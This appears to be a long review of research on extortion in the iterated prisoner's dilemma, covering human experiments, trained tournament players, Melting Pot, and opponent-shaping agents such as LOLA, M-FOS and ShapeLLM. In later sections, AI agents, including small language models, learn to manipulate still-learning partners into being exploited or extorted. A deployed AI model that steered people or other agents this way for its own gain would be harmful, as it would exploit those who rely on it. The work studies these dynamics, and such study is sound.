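Sixty rounds may be too few to learn how a randomising opponent behaves, and people may treat a machine differently from a person. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, tested both possibilities with 256 students at Zhejiang University. Each student played 60 or 500 rounds against either the strong extortionate or the strong generous program from the German experiment, with instructions that either revealed or concealed that the opponent was a fixed computer program. Each of the eight combinations had 32 participants.

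| Rounds | Did people know it was a program? | Which program scored more? |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | No | Generous |
| 500 | No | Generous, by a wider margin |
| 60 | Yes | No significant difference |
| 500 | Yes | Extortionate, 2.94 to 2.26 |

Extortion won only when people knew what they were playing against and had time to learn. When both conditions held, their cooperation with the extortionate program rose from 56 percent in the first 100 rounds to 76 percent in the last 100. In the last 60 rounds the program averaged 3.13 points, more than mutual cooperation yields. The relation it enforces between the two players' scores implies that its partners averaged about 1.65 points over the whole game, while those facing the generous program averaged about 2.75.

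Among people who didn't know that the opponent was a program, cooperation with the extortioner fell rather than rose over the 500 rounds. Slow learning is therefore unlikely to explain the earlier result.

People who know they are playing a program have two fewer reasons to refuse its demands. Wang and colleagues emphasise the first, that people expect less fairness from a machine. The second is that the instructions described the program as fixed, and on Press and Dyson's account, refusing a player who can't change its demand is pointless. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, which imply different results for programs that adapt. An adaptive program could also extort people if they simply don't resent machines, but if they gave in because refusing was futile, they might resist a program that could back down.

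The generous program's weakness also contributed to the size of the win. People cooperated about equally with the two programs, 68 and 65 percent of the time, but when cooperation falls short, a generous program loses three points for every point its partner loses. Over the full 500 rounds, the extortioner still averaged slightly less than the 3 points it would have earned from mutual cooperation. Wang and colleagues add that people could have escaped extortion if the experiment had let them leave the game.

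### Strategies that make extortion unprofitable

Press and Dyson held the extortioner's strategy fixed and let the partner adapt. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, reversed the roles. They call a fixed strategy "unbending" if an extortioner who faces it earns less the larger the factor it demands. (Their formal definition also requires that the extortioner can't change the result by scaling its reactions up or down, which is what the divisor of 26 did above.)

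Generous zero-determinant strategies have this property. The one in the table below always cooperates after its opponent has cooperated, and when the players don't fully cooperate, its score falls below the mutual cooperation score by twice as much as its opponent's. One version of it is (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4). When an extortioner plays a generous player, each enforces a different linear relation between their scores, so only one pair of scores satisfies both.

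| Factor demanded | Extortioner's score against a full cooperator | Full cooperator's score | Extortioner's score against the generous player | Generous player's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal split) | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 1.5 | 3.31 | 2.54 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 2.25 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 | 2.20 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 1.59 | 2.11 | 1.22 |

An extortioner earns more by raising its extortion factor against the full cooperator, but each increase lowers its score against the generous player. If it adjusts the factor to raise its own score against the generous player, it will end up at a factor of 1, where the two split the payoff equally. At any higher factor it still outscores the generous player, but it earns less than it would with a lower factor.

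Standing firm also lowers the generous player's score. At an extortion factor of 3, it gets 1.40 points a round, compared with 1.91 if it gives in. That loss of about half a point a round gains it nothing if the extortioner never adjusts, but if the extortioner comes down to an equal split, the generous player gets 1.09 points more than it would by giving in. The two theories therefore agree more than they seem to, because in both the player who adapts gives way to the one who doesn't.

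Chen and Fu also let both players learn at different speeds, and report that unbending players can still bring about fair cooperation if they stay somewhat firm. They concede that people may struggle to recognise extortion while it is happening and may give up resisting too soon.

An unbending strategy can still exploit a cooperative opponent. One example is PSO Gambler, which a machine-learning procedure produced for tournaments. Its cooperation probabilities are (1, 0.52, 0, 0.12), so after defecting against a cooperator it defects again, as win-stay, lose-shift does. Against an extortioner with a factor of 2, it scores 1.5 points and holds the extortioner to 2.0. Win-stay, lose-shift is unbending only when mutual defection gives the two players a higher combined score than one exploiting the other. The usual payoffs don't meet this condition, since mutual defection gives a total of 2 points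 and exploitation gives 5.

Unbending players may also help sustain cooperation among those around them. *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024) describes simulations in which players interact with their neighbours. The share of unbending PSO Gamblers stayed almost constant as extortioners raised their extortion factors, and they made cooperation more resilient.

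### People as extortioners, and language models as their targets

In later experiments, people could use extortion themselves. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people try to get more than their partners, but succeed only where extortion can be part of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other. Where it could not, attempts at extortion made cooperation collapse.

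Unequal power makes extortion easier. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (2016), Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski studied groups in which one player had a stronger position than the others. In the treatment where group members could be replaced, 13 of the 29 stronger players behaved as extortioners. They earned 27.1 cents a round and their partners earned 16.1, while the other stronger players and their partners earned 22.1 each. The comparison probably overstates the gain from extortion, because the stronger players chose how to behave, and those with compliant partners had more opportunity to extort.

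A bonus for winning has a similar effect. Becks and Milinski's *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019) reports that extortioners who received the bonus did not yield when their partners defected in protest. According to Chen and Fu's account of the experiment, some partners gave up trying to discipline the extortioners, though occasional defections still reduced the extortioners' earnings. Costly refusal works much less well against someone who is paid to come out ahead than against someone who wants a high score.

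*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open-weight language models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, in 30-round games against the four programs from the German experiment. It measured how much more often each model cooperated with the generous programs than with the extortionate ones. For people, the difference had been about 34 percentage points. Among the three models trained in step-by-step reasoning, it was 53 points for Qwen3-8B, 33 for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and 2 for Olmo-3-7B-Think. It averaged −3 for the two ordinary instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 3 12B. Llama became more likely to cooperate after the program had exploited it.

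The reasoning models' refusals resemble people's punishment of extortion, but the reason seems different. In its written reasoning, Qwen often compared the payoffs for a single round, where defection always scores higher, and ignored later rounds. When Jung and colleagues reminded it that the best move in one round might not give the highest total, the difference between its cooperation with generous programs and with extortionate ones grew from 53 to 80 points. It kept cooperating with the generous programs and quickly stopped cooperating with the extortionate ones, even though cooperating with both would have earned it the most. The same reminder did not increase this difference in the instruction-tuned model they tested.

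## Reinforcement learners trained against mixed partners

A reinforcement learning agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward in future. It isn't told which opponents to exploit, so if it treats harmless and retaliatory partners differently, it must have learned to do so from its rewards. The Q-learners that faced tit-for-tat in the 1990s are simple examples. Later researchers trained agents with much more complex decision rules, and what those agents learned depended heavily on which partners they trained against.

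### One teacher at a time

Lerer and Peysakhovich gave selfish learners a single partner each in a small video game called Coins. Two players move around a five-by-five board where coins appear in two colours, one for each player. A player gains 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Cooperating means leaving the other player's coins alone. The game has no move labelled "cooperate" or "defect", so an agent has to judge its partner from a long series of steps.

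They first trained pairs of agents in two ways. Agents rewarded only for their own points learned to grab every coin, and agents rewarded for both players' points learned to take only their own colour. From these two policies, one defecting and one cooperative, they built a conditional cooperator that works as follows:

1. It starts with the cooperative policy and compares each of its partner's moves with the move that policy recommends.
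2. If the two differ, it simulates the game many times from the partner's actual move and many times from the recommended one, with both players cooperating afterwards. The difference in the partner's average points estimates what the partner gained by deviating.
3. It adds these gains to a running total and keeps cooperating while the total is below a threshold.
4. When the total passes the threshold, it runs more simulations to find how many turns of the defecting policy would cost the partner more than α times what it gained, where α is greater than 1.
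5. It defects for that many turns, resets the total to zero and returns to cooperation.

A higher threshold protects the partner from being punished for estimation errors, but also lets it get away with a little cheating. A higher α makes punishment more severe, whether the partner cheated or was falsely accused.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the same rule requires at least two rounds of punishment when α is above 1. A partner gains 2 points by defecting on a cooperator and loses 2 in each round of mutual defection that replaces mutual cooperation, so one round of punishment would only cancel the gain. Win-stay, lose-shift punishes for only one round, so constant defection scores slightly more against it than cooperation does. Against two rounds of punishment, a constant defector earns 5, 1 and 1 points, then repeats the cycle. At δ = 0.9 this is worth 24.8 points, compared with 30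 for cooperating. Unlike tit-for-tat, the agent returns to cooperation without waiting for its partner to cooperate, so a constant defector exploits it once per cycle.

Lerer and Peysakhovich also built a version of grim trigger, which defected forever as soon as its partner's move differed from the recommended one. Two copies of it averaged 2 points each in Coins, no better than two defectors. A player can cross the board by many equally cooperative routes, but this agent treated all but one of them as defection. Measuring what the partner gained avoids this problem, because a harmless detour gains the partner nothing.

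The table gives the average points per game for the player on the left.

| Player | Partner: cooperative policy | Partner: defecting policy | Partner: conditional cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative policy | 68 | −56 | 65 |
| Defecting policy | 109 | 2 | 32 |
| Conditional cooperator | 69 | −14 | 63 |

For the teaching experiment, they fixed the policy of one player, the Teacher, and trained a new selfish agent against it from scratch. The learner learned to exploit the cooperative policy but to cooperate with the conditional cooperator. It also learned to grab every coin when the Teacher was a defector, though slowly, because the skilled defector collected coins so fast that a beginner had little chance to learn from any. The table shows what the learners had to gain, although its scores come from matches between finished policies. Defecting earns 41 points more than cooperating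 against the cooperative policy and 33 points less against the conditional cooperator. Retaliating also benefited the Teacher, since both players earned more when the Teacher was the conditional cooperator than when it was purely selfish.

This shows directly that reward alone can produce both kinds of behaviour, but not that any learner could tell the Teachers apart. Each learner met only one Teacher and had thousands of games to adapt to it. If the learner trained on the cooperative Teacher were moved to the conditional cooperator, it would presumably keep grabbing coins and be punished until further training changed its habits. Training on both Teachers in turn might not have been enough for a learner to distinguish them. The network that Lerer and Peysakhovich describe for Coins takes only the current board as input, and they point out that an agent without memory can't base its behaviour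 on whether its partner cooperated earlier. A learner with that network would have no record from which to work out which Teacher it had.

The conditional cooperator keeps a record but uses it only to detect cheating. It earned 69 of the 109 points available against the cooperative policy. It also ignores how its partner learns, whereas later agents tried to influence their partners' learning directly.

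A fixed Teacher matters because two learners may never learn to cooperate with each other. In a separate test, Lerer and Peysakhovich trained pairs of agents that remembered the previous round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Games averaged 20 rounds and began as if both players had just cooperated. Cooperation emerged reliably only when the payoffs made it the better choice even in a single round, at which point the game was no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Other learning rules can do better under the right conditions, as Bertrand and colleagues showed with Q-learners.

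### A pool of 170 opponents

Training against many opponents at once prevents a learner from fitting its strategy to one partner. In *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) used the Axelrod library to train players against a collection of more than 170 strategies. They use the term "reinforcement learning" broadly, since most of their players came from an evolutionary algorithm. It played 40 variants against the pool, kept the ten best, produced new variants from them by mutation and recombination, and repeated this for 500 generations. They usually trained players to maximize average score.

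They trained several kinds of rule. The simplest were lookup tables, which list a move for each recent history, and "Gamblers", which instead list a probability of cooperating. They also trained finite state machines, versions of those machines with random transitions, and small neural networks that took 17 facts about the match as input, such as how often each player had cooperated.

Harper and colleagues then ran a tournament of 176 strategies with the usual payoffs and 200 rounds per match, and repeated it 50,000 times. Trained players took the first eleven places. The winner was a lookup table with 64 entries, one for each combination of the opponent's first two moves, the opponent's last two and its own last two. It averaged 2.955 points a round. Tit-for-tat never won. Most of the trained players had learned from an earlier version of the library that lacked several of these opponents,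 so they didn't succeed only by memorising the field.

The best players never defected first. They cooperated throughout with other high scorers, retaliated quickly against opponents that defected, and exploited those that tolerated defection. This earned them points but won them few matches. The lookup table outscored at most 53 of its 175 opponents in any tournament. A constant defector typically outscored about 162 and one of the extortionate strategies about 151, but neither reached the top fifteen by average score.

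A player that never defects first can't discover that an opponent is an unconditional cooperator. The tournament included one, called Cooperator, and the winner gave up 2 points a round by cooperating with it. Spread over 175 opponents, that lowered its overall average by 0.011 points, more than ten times the gap between first and second place. But a probe that provoked one grim trigger player into permanent defection would have lowered the average by almost exactly as much, and the field contained several strategies that never forgive or forgive only slowly. Harper and colleagues suggest that the harsh retaliators in the training pool may be why training did not produce extortion. These retaliators would explain the absence of probing equally well, since one grim player for each harmless one is roughly enough to cancel the gain from probing.

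The trained players sorted their opponents during a match by how they opened. Lookup tables that recorded the opening moves generally outscored those that didn't, and a player with such a table can treat an opponent differently in round 150 because of what it did in round 1. Since the trained player opens by cooperating, the opening shows which opponents defect without provocation, but not which of the others would retaliate.

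PSO Gambler, the unbending player described earlier, was one of the simpler trained players. It never exploits an unconditional cooperator that makes no errors. But if the cooperator defects once by mistake, there is about an even chance that PSO Gambler will exploit it for the rest of the match. Harper and colleagues write that the winners exploit "weaker strategies that attempt to defect", a group that includes cooperators that defect by mistake but not players that have never defected.

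Harper and colleagues also ran tournaments in which 5 percent of moves flipped at random. This noise gives a cooperative player some evidence it would lack in a noiseless match, because over 200 rounds it defects by accident about ten times and can see how its opponent responds. DBS, a program written by hand to model its opponent and allow for accidents, won 75 percent of the noisy tournaments, and two players trained under noise usually finished close behind. Harper and colleagues describe the leaders much as before, as players that don't defect first and soon learn to punish, so there's little sign that training taught players to use the accidents to find opponents that don't retaliate.

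### What winning depends on

All these rankings depend on who else is playing. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran about 45,600 tournaments among random groups of 3 to 195 strategies from the same library. Some tournaments had noise, some had matches of random length, and some had both. No strategy did well in every kind of tournament. Trained players dominated the standard tournaments, and those trained under noise generalised best.

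Axelrod advised players not to envy the opponent's score, not to defect first, to reciprocate, and not to be too clever. Glynatsi and colleagues keep the advice against defecting first for long or noiseless games, and adjust reciprocity to the setting, with less forgiveness in short matches and more under noise. They reverse the advice on envy and cleverness because their successful players were clever and a little envious. They measured envy by how closely a player's behaviour resembled a zero-determinant strategy, using a method from *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*. They also found that winners tended to cooperate about as often as the average player in their tournament.

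Their statistics give a rough estimate of how much being exploitable lowers a player's rank. In standard tournaments, other things equal, a player that always cooperated after being exploited ranked lower than one that never did, by about 30 percent of the field. In tournaments where matches ended at random, the difference was about 41 percent. These are associations across many strategies, and they don't mean that it is best never to cooperate after being exploited. Winners often cooperated about half the time after an opponent had defected on them.

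Based on the earlier tournament, Glynatsi and colleagues conjecture that envious winners may exploit weak opponents selectively while cooperating with strong ones. Their own data can't confirm this because they don't show how each player treated each opponent. The closest evidence is how winners behaved after defecting on a cooperator. In noiseless tournaments, one group of winners was fairly willing to return to cooperation, while another was much more inclined to keep exploiting.

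Deliberate testing did succeed in one environment, tournaments with both noise and random endings. Two of the five best strategies there were versions of Prober, which tests the opponent with a fixed sequence of opening moves. Noise makes a probe harder to distinguish from an accident and leaves fewer long stretches of cooperation for it to disrupt, while a short match limits how long an opponent can retaliate. Only 117 of these tournaments had realistic levels of both noise and random endings, so the exact ranking of strategies is less certain than in the other environments.

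### Partners met only at the test

The players in these tournaments had met many of their opponents in training, whereas Melting Pot tests agents on strangers. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán et al., 2021) describes its first edition, which contains 21 small video games and more than 80 test scenarios. Researchers may train agents in a game for as long as they like, but not with the partners that appear in its scenarios. The agents can't keep training during the test, so they have to work out what a stranger is like from their memory of the current episode.

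In the eight-player prisoner's dilemma, the resources that players collect determine their moves. When one player fires a beam at another, both score points based on what they are carrying. A player with three cooperative resources and one defecting resource counts as cooperating three-quarters of the time. At the usual payoffs, it would score 3.5 points against a full cooperator. Defection is therefore a matter of degree, and because players can't see what others carry, they discover it only when they interact.

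The main score is the average reward of the agents under test and excludes their partners' rewards, so an agent placed among unconditional cooperators scores higher by exploiting them. Leibo and colleagues record the effect on the partners as a secondary measure. The 2022 edition, by Agapiou and colleagues, has some prisoner's dilemma scenarios with unconditional cooperators and others with grim players.

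One study compared three learning algorithms, each in an ordinary version that pursued its own reward and a "prosocial" version that pursued the group's. Each agent trained for a billion steps alongside others of its own kind. The three ordinary versions scored about equally in games that mix common and conflicting interests. Prosocial agents did worse overall. In two coordination games they matched the ordinary agents in training but scored much closer to chance with strangers. They had trained only with cooperators and learned only to cooperate, so defectors exploited them in the test. They did better in a game about cleaning a shared river, where no ordinary agent learned to do significantly better than chance.

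None of these results shows an agent distinguishing harmless partners from grim ones. Training with copies of oneself is poor preparation for doing so, since selfish agents tend to become defectors together and prosocial ones never meet retaliation. An average score also can't show whether an agent makes the distinction. Melting Pot rescales scores so that the worst agent in each scenario gets 0 and the best gets 1. The table shows how four simple agents would score under that system in 100 rounds of the ordinary two-player game. The third is the prober whose losses were worked out earlier. Against grim trigger, it earns 5 points in round 1, nothing in rounds 2 and 3, when it cooperates, and 1 point in each of the other 97 rounds.

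| Agent | Points against an unconditional cooperator | Points against grim trigger | Rescaled scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 300 | 300 | 0 and 1 | 0.50 |
| Always defects | 500 | 104 | 1 and 0.19 | 0.60 |
| Probes once, then adapts | 498 | 102 | 0.99 and 0.19 | 0.59 |
| Chooses at random | 400 | 57 | 0.50 and 0 | 0.25 |

The agent that always defects scores slightly higher on average than the only agent that learns about its opponent. Against the unconditional cooperator, the agent that always cooperates does worse than one that moves at random. To find out whether an agent tells the exploitable partner from the retaliatory one, a researcher would have to compare how it treats them after each has had a chance to respond to a defection.

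The usual benchmark for a score of 1 raises a further problem. Leibo and colleagues set it with "exploiters", agents trained directly on one test scenario. Like the learners in Coins, an exploiter adapts to its partners over a long period of training, so it doesn't have to identify them once the test begins. An agent that meets either a cooperator or a grim player without knowing which can't match both exploiters, because it can find out only by defecting. (The exploiters had limits of their own. In some games their selfishness left them worse off than agents trained in the normal way.)

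### More recent training

The trained players and the Coins learners date from 2017 and 2018, and the two editions of Melting Pot from 2021 and 2022. All of them used small networks or tables that learned one game from scratch, so they are weak evidence about what a large model with general knowledge would do. The tournament that Knight, Campbell and colleagues described in 2025 supports the older ranking, with machine-trained strategies again near the top, but one can't tell from a ranking how a player identifies its opponents.

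*A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies* comes closer to training on a mixture. Its learners updated their tables of estimates while playing classic strategies, and their objective combined their own payoff with their advantage over the opponent. They learned a strategy called memory-two bilateral reciprocity, which uses the last two rounds and earned higher payoffs against nearly every strategy in the study. Two rounds are enough to connect a defection with the reply to it, so such a player could in principle probe. Adding the strategy to a large population raised the population's total payoff, which suggests that it doesn't earn its points mainly by exploitation. At the usual payoffs, a round in which one player exploits another earns the pair 5 points, compared with 6 when both cooperate.

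## Agents that steer opponents who are still learning

A naive learner shifts predictably towards whatever its partner makes profitable, so a partner who anticipates these shifts can steer it. Researchers call this opponent shaping. Press and Dyson's extortioners do it with a rule calculated in advance, whereas the agents in this section had to learn how to do it.

Most of this research uses a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives its partner 2. Mutual cooperation therefore pays 1 each and mutual defection 0, while a lone defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. (Some of the papers subtract 2 from every payoff. The scores below add it back.)

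### Anticipating the opponent's next update

Suppose an agent returns a fraction *x* of its partner's cooperative moves and always answers defection with defection. Its partner is a naive learner that cooperates at random in a fraction *y* of rounds. The agent then cooperates in a fraction *xy* of rounds, so over a long game the average payoffs per round are:

- for the agent, *V*₁ = 2*y* − *xy*
- for the learner, *V*₂ = 2*xy* − *y* = (2*x* − 1)*y*

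The learner gains by cooperating more when *x* is above 1/2 and less when it is below. If the agent is also naive, it treats *y* as fixed and lowers *x*, because returning less cooperation saves it points. Once *x* falls below 1/2, the learner starts cooperating less.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed an agent that takes the learner's next update into account. They call the method LOLA. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that determine the two players' strategies. A naive opponent changes θ₂ by η∇₂*V*₂, a step of size η in the direction that raises its own payoff fastest. A LOLA agent tries to maximise its payoff after that step, *V*₁(θ₁, θ₂ + η∇₂*V*₂). A linear approximation gives its update rule:

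θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ∇₁*V*₁ + δη(∇₂*V*₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂*V*₂

- δ∇₁*V*₁ is the step a naive learner would take, with step size δ. In the example, the slope ∇₁*V*₁ is −*y*.
- ∇₂*V*₁ measures how much the agent gains when the opponent's strategy changes. In the example it is 2 − *x*.
- ∇₁∇₂*V*₂ measures how the agent's strategy alters the direction in which the opponent learns. In the example it is 2, because raising *x* makes cooperation more profitable for the learner.
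- η is the size of the step that the agent expects the opponent to take.

In the example, *x* therefore changes by δ(−*y* + 2η(2 − *x*)). When *x* and *y* are both 0.6, a naive agent lowers *x*, but a LOLA agent raises it if η is more than about 0.21. The LOLA agent gives up some points now because reciprocating will lead the learner to cooperate.

Foerster and colleagues tested the rule using strategies with a memory of one round. The table gives the average payoff per round for the player on the left, with its opponent's in brackets. Second-order LOLA assumes its opponent uses LOLA.

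| Player | Against a naive learner | Against LOLA | Against second-order LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | 0.01 (0.01) | 0.46 (0.72) | 0.54 (0.54) |
| LOLA | 0.72 (0.46) | 0.96 (0.96) | 0.86 (0.83) |

Two naive learners end up defecting, while two LOLA agents nearly always cooperate, mostly by playing tit-for-tat. When a LOLA agent plays a naive learner, it earns more than the learner, but the learner also earns much more than it would against another naive learner. The LOLA agent's 0.72 is less than the 1 point it would get from mutual cooperation, so on average it does better than the learner without fully exploiting it.

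In its basic form, LOLA also needs to know the opponent's parameters and payoffs. In Coins, about 80 percent of the coins that a pair of LOLA agents picked up were of their own colour when they knew each other's parameters, compared with about 60 percent when they had to estimate the parameters from each other's play. LOLA looks only one update ahead, and it assumes that the opponent is naive, which is false when two LOLA agents meet.

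### Treating a whole learning run as one game

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, removed the need to calculate the opponent's updates. In their method, M-FOS, a whole game of the prisoner's dilemma counts as a single move in a longer "meta-game":

1. M-FOS observes the strategies that both players used in the last game.
2. It chooses its own strategy for the next game.
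3. The two strategies play each other, and M-FOS receives its score as a reward.
4. The opponent updates its strategy by its own learning rule, and the cycle repeats, for 100 updates in the simple games.

Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains M-FOS to maximise its total reward over all 100 games. M-FOS can accept a low score in early games if this leads the opponent to play in a way that gives M-FOS a higher score later, and it doesn't need information about how the opponent learns. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), M-FOS starts with tit-for-tat to encourage a naive learner to cooperate.

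The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* reports that M-FOS scored above the mutual cooperation score against every other method in the comparison, including LOLA. Naive learners scored less than 0 against M-FOS, which they could have avoided by always defecting. They adapted so slowly that M-FOS changed its strategy before they had found a good reply to the last one.

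The researchers then gave the learner the unrealistic advantage of seeing M-FOS's next strategy in advance, with time to find a nearly optimal reply. M-FOS still averaged 1.29 points, this time by extortion. In the example above, an agent that returns five in seven cooperative moves earns the same 1.29 points from a learner that always cooperates. The learner earns 0.43, which corresponds to an extortion factor of 3. A better learner therefore avoided the worst losses but still got only the small share that Press and Dyson's theory predicts.

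M-FOS agents cooperated with each other when Lu and colleagues first trained each one only with naive learners, then gradually replaced the learners with other M-FOS agents. M-FOS also led its partners to full cooperation when its reward was the average of both players' scores. Where an agent steers a learner depends on what the agent's reward favours.

### Language models as shapers

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi adapted this approach to language models. Their method, ShapeLLM, builds on M-FOS and its simpler successor, Shaper, from *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023). Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model with about 2 billion parameters. A prompt described the game and the previous round, and the model replied with a single token, such as "C" or "D".

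Each trial consisted of five successive 20-round games, with five such series running in parallel. The naive learner updated its weights after every game. The shaper updated only at the end of the trial, to maximise its total reward, and its prompt also included counts of how often each outcome had occurred so far. These counts let it detect how the learner was changing. A naive learner given a similar summary did not become a shaper, so the counts were not enough on their own.

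After training, each pair played 100 more games. The table gives average payoffs per round.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its naive partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, with a bonus to the shaper for mutual cooperation | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

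In matching pennies, one player wins if both choose the same side of a coin and the other wins if they differ, so a predictable player loses. In stag hunt, both players do best by hunting a stag together, but a player who doubts its partner is safer hunting a hare. Nine in ten pairs of naive learners settled on hares, while every pair with a shaper settled on stags. In chicken, when two naive learners play, one ends up yielding to the other. When a shaper played a naive learner, it made the learner yield.

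Judging from the scores in the prisoner's dilemma, defecting on a cooperator earned about 4 points, mutual cooperation 3, mutual defection 1 and being exploited 0. By the end of training, the shaper was defecting in nearly every round while the learner was cooperating. The shaper had first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it steady while the learner kept cooperating, and finally reduced it to almost nothing. Learners that were less cooperative at the start needed longer encouragement, but they ended up scoring between 0.01 and 0.07.

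The learner could have guaranteed 1 point a round by always defecting, so its score of 0.10 reflects its own failure to learn as well as the shaper's success. Both players were small models that could answer only with a fixed token and couldn't reason in writing first. Garcia Segura and colleagues leave open whether larger models would be easier or harder to shape. The result shows that a language model can learn to exploit another in training, but it gives little idea of how well a more capable learner would resist.

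### Which learners can be pushed furthest

In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) asked how much a player can earn against a learner whose average regret shrinks towards zero. They used ordinary regret, not policy regret.

Their benchmark is the Stackelberg value. This is the most a player can earn per round by committing to one fixed plan, which may mix moves at random, when the learner makes its best reply. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) judges players who steer learners by the same benchmark. Deng and colleagues proved four results about it:

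- Under mild assumptions, a player can guarantee itself at least the Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner.
- It can't earn more than this if the learner has only two moves.
- It can sometimes earn more if the learner has at least three moves and is "mean-based", which means that it favours whichever move has the best average record so far.
- It can't earn more if the learner also has no swap regret. Such a learner could not have gained by going back and replacing one of its moves with another wherever it had played it.

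A small game shows how a mean-based learner loses out. The leader chooses X or Y and the learner chooses Left, Middle or Right. The leader's payoff is listed first.

| Learner's move | Leader plays X | Leader plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1, 3 | 1, 0 |
| Middle | 0, 0 | 0, 4 |
| Right | 0, 2 | 2, 2 |

The leader would like to play Y while the learner plays Right. But if the leader always plays Y, the learner will choose Middle and the leader will get nothing. To make Right the learner's best reply, the leader has to play X at least half the time, which limits its average to 1 point. Always playing X also earns the leader 1 point, because the learner replies with Left. The Stackelberg value is therefore 1.

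The leader can do better by changing its play halfway through. Suppose the learner always chooses the move that would have earned the most so far.

| Rounds | Leader | Learner | Leader's points | Learner's points | Totals each move would have earned by the end (Left, Middle, Right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | X | Left | 100 | 300 | 300, 0, 200 |
| 101–150 | Y | Left | 50 | 0 | 300, 200, 300 |
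| 151–200 | Y | Right | 100 | 100 | 300, 400, 400 |

The leader averages 1.25 points. The learner averages 2 and would have averaged 3 if the leader had always played X. The learner still has no ordinary regret, because its 400 points equal what the best single move would have earned. Middle has become the best choice, but its poor results from the first half obscure this. A learner that checked its swap regret would find that replacing Right with Middle in the last 50 rounds would have earned 100 more points.

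The limit for learners with two moves helps explain Littman and Stone's results with Bully. Bully's opponent chose between cooperating and defecting each round. The Stackelberg values are 1 in their prisoner's dilemma and 3.5 in chicken, and Bully's scores against the learner without memory were close to these, allowing for the learner's random moves.

A learner that chooses among strategies for a whole repeated game has far more than two options. In Garcia Segura and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, a learner that plays its best reply earns at least 1 point a round, which limits its partner to about 3.67. The shaper earned 3.96, which was possible only because the learner had not found its best reply.

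*Playing against no-regret players* (2022) shows that a leader facing two learners instead of one can end up with less than its Stackelberg value. The leader then has only a different guarantee, based on an equilibrium in which the learners can coordinate their replies. A leader can more easily earn above its Stackelberg value against a mean-based learner than against one with no swap regret, but finding the right plan can take much longer. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) describes games in which the number of rounds needed grows exponentially with the number of moves against a mean-based learner, but only polynomially against a no-swap-regret learner.

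### How extortion turns into cooperation

An agent that steers naive learners may also meet agents like itself. In the 2024 paper *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans and colleagues explain why such encounters can lead to cooperation, and why that cooperation requires some naive learners to be present. They call an agent "learning-aware" if it takes into account how its partners' strategies change from game to game.

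The first experiments used agents with memory-one strategies, which set a probability of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, plus a fifth probability for the opening move. A learning-aware agent trained against naive learners learned an extortion strategy much like Press and Dyson's, even if it started out always defecting.

The earlier example, in which an agent returns a fraction *x* of its partner's cooperation, shows how such agents come to cooperate with each other.

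1. Suppose every agent always defects, so *x* is 0. Cooperating costs a player 1 point and brings nothing in return. Two learning-aware agents have no reason to change, and groups made up only of such agents stayed in mutual defection.
2. Against a naive learner, an agent has a reason to reward cooperation, because the learner will then cooperate more in later games. This pushes *x* above 1/2. The agent has no reason to return everything, so it becomes an extortioner.
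3. Now two extortioners meet. Neither changes its strategy quickly enough for the other to steer it from one game to the next, so each simply learns the best reply to the other's current rule. If *x* is 5/7, an extra cooperative move costs 1 point and brings back 10/7 on average. Both therefore learn to cooperate more.
4. As each agent cooperates more readily, cooperation becomes more profitable for the other. In a mixed group, naive learners keep pulling the agents towards extortion while the other learning-aware agents pull them towards cooperation. With both present, the learning-aware agents end up cooperating fully with each other.

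When a group mixes learning-aware agents with naive learners, unconditional defection is no longer an equilibrium, because a defector could earn more by rewarding naive learners who cooperate. Tit-for-tat isn't an equilibrium either, since a slightly different rule steers naive learners faster. Cooperation among the learning-aware agents therefore depends on having naive learners to exploit.

Meulemans and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain LOLA. A LOLA agent models its opponent as a naive learner that starts from the opponent's current strategy. If the agent simulates only a few updates, this learner still resembles another LOLA agent, so both pressures affect the agent's calculations. With 20 simulated updates, only the pressure to extort remained. Two such agents tried to extort each other and both scored poorly, while a new naive learner that trained against one of them gave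 in to the extortion.

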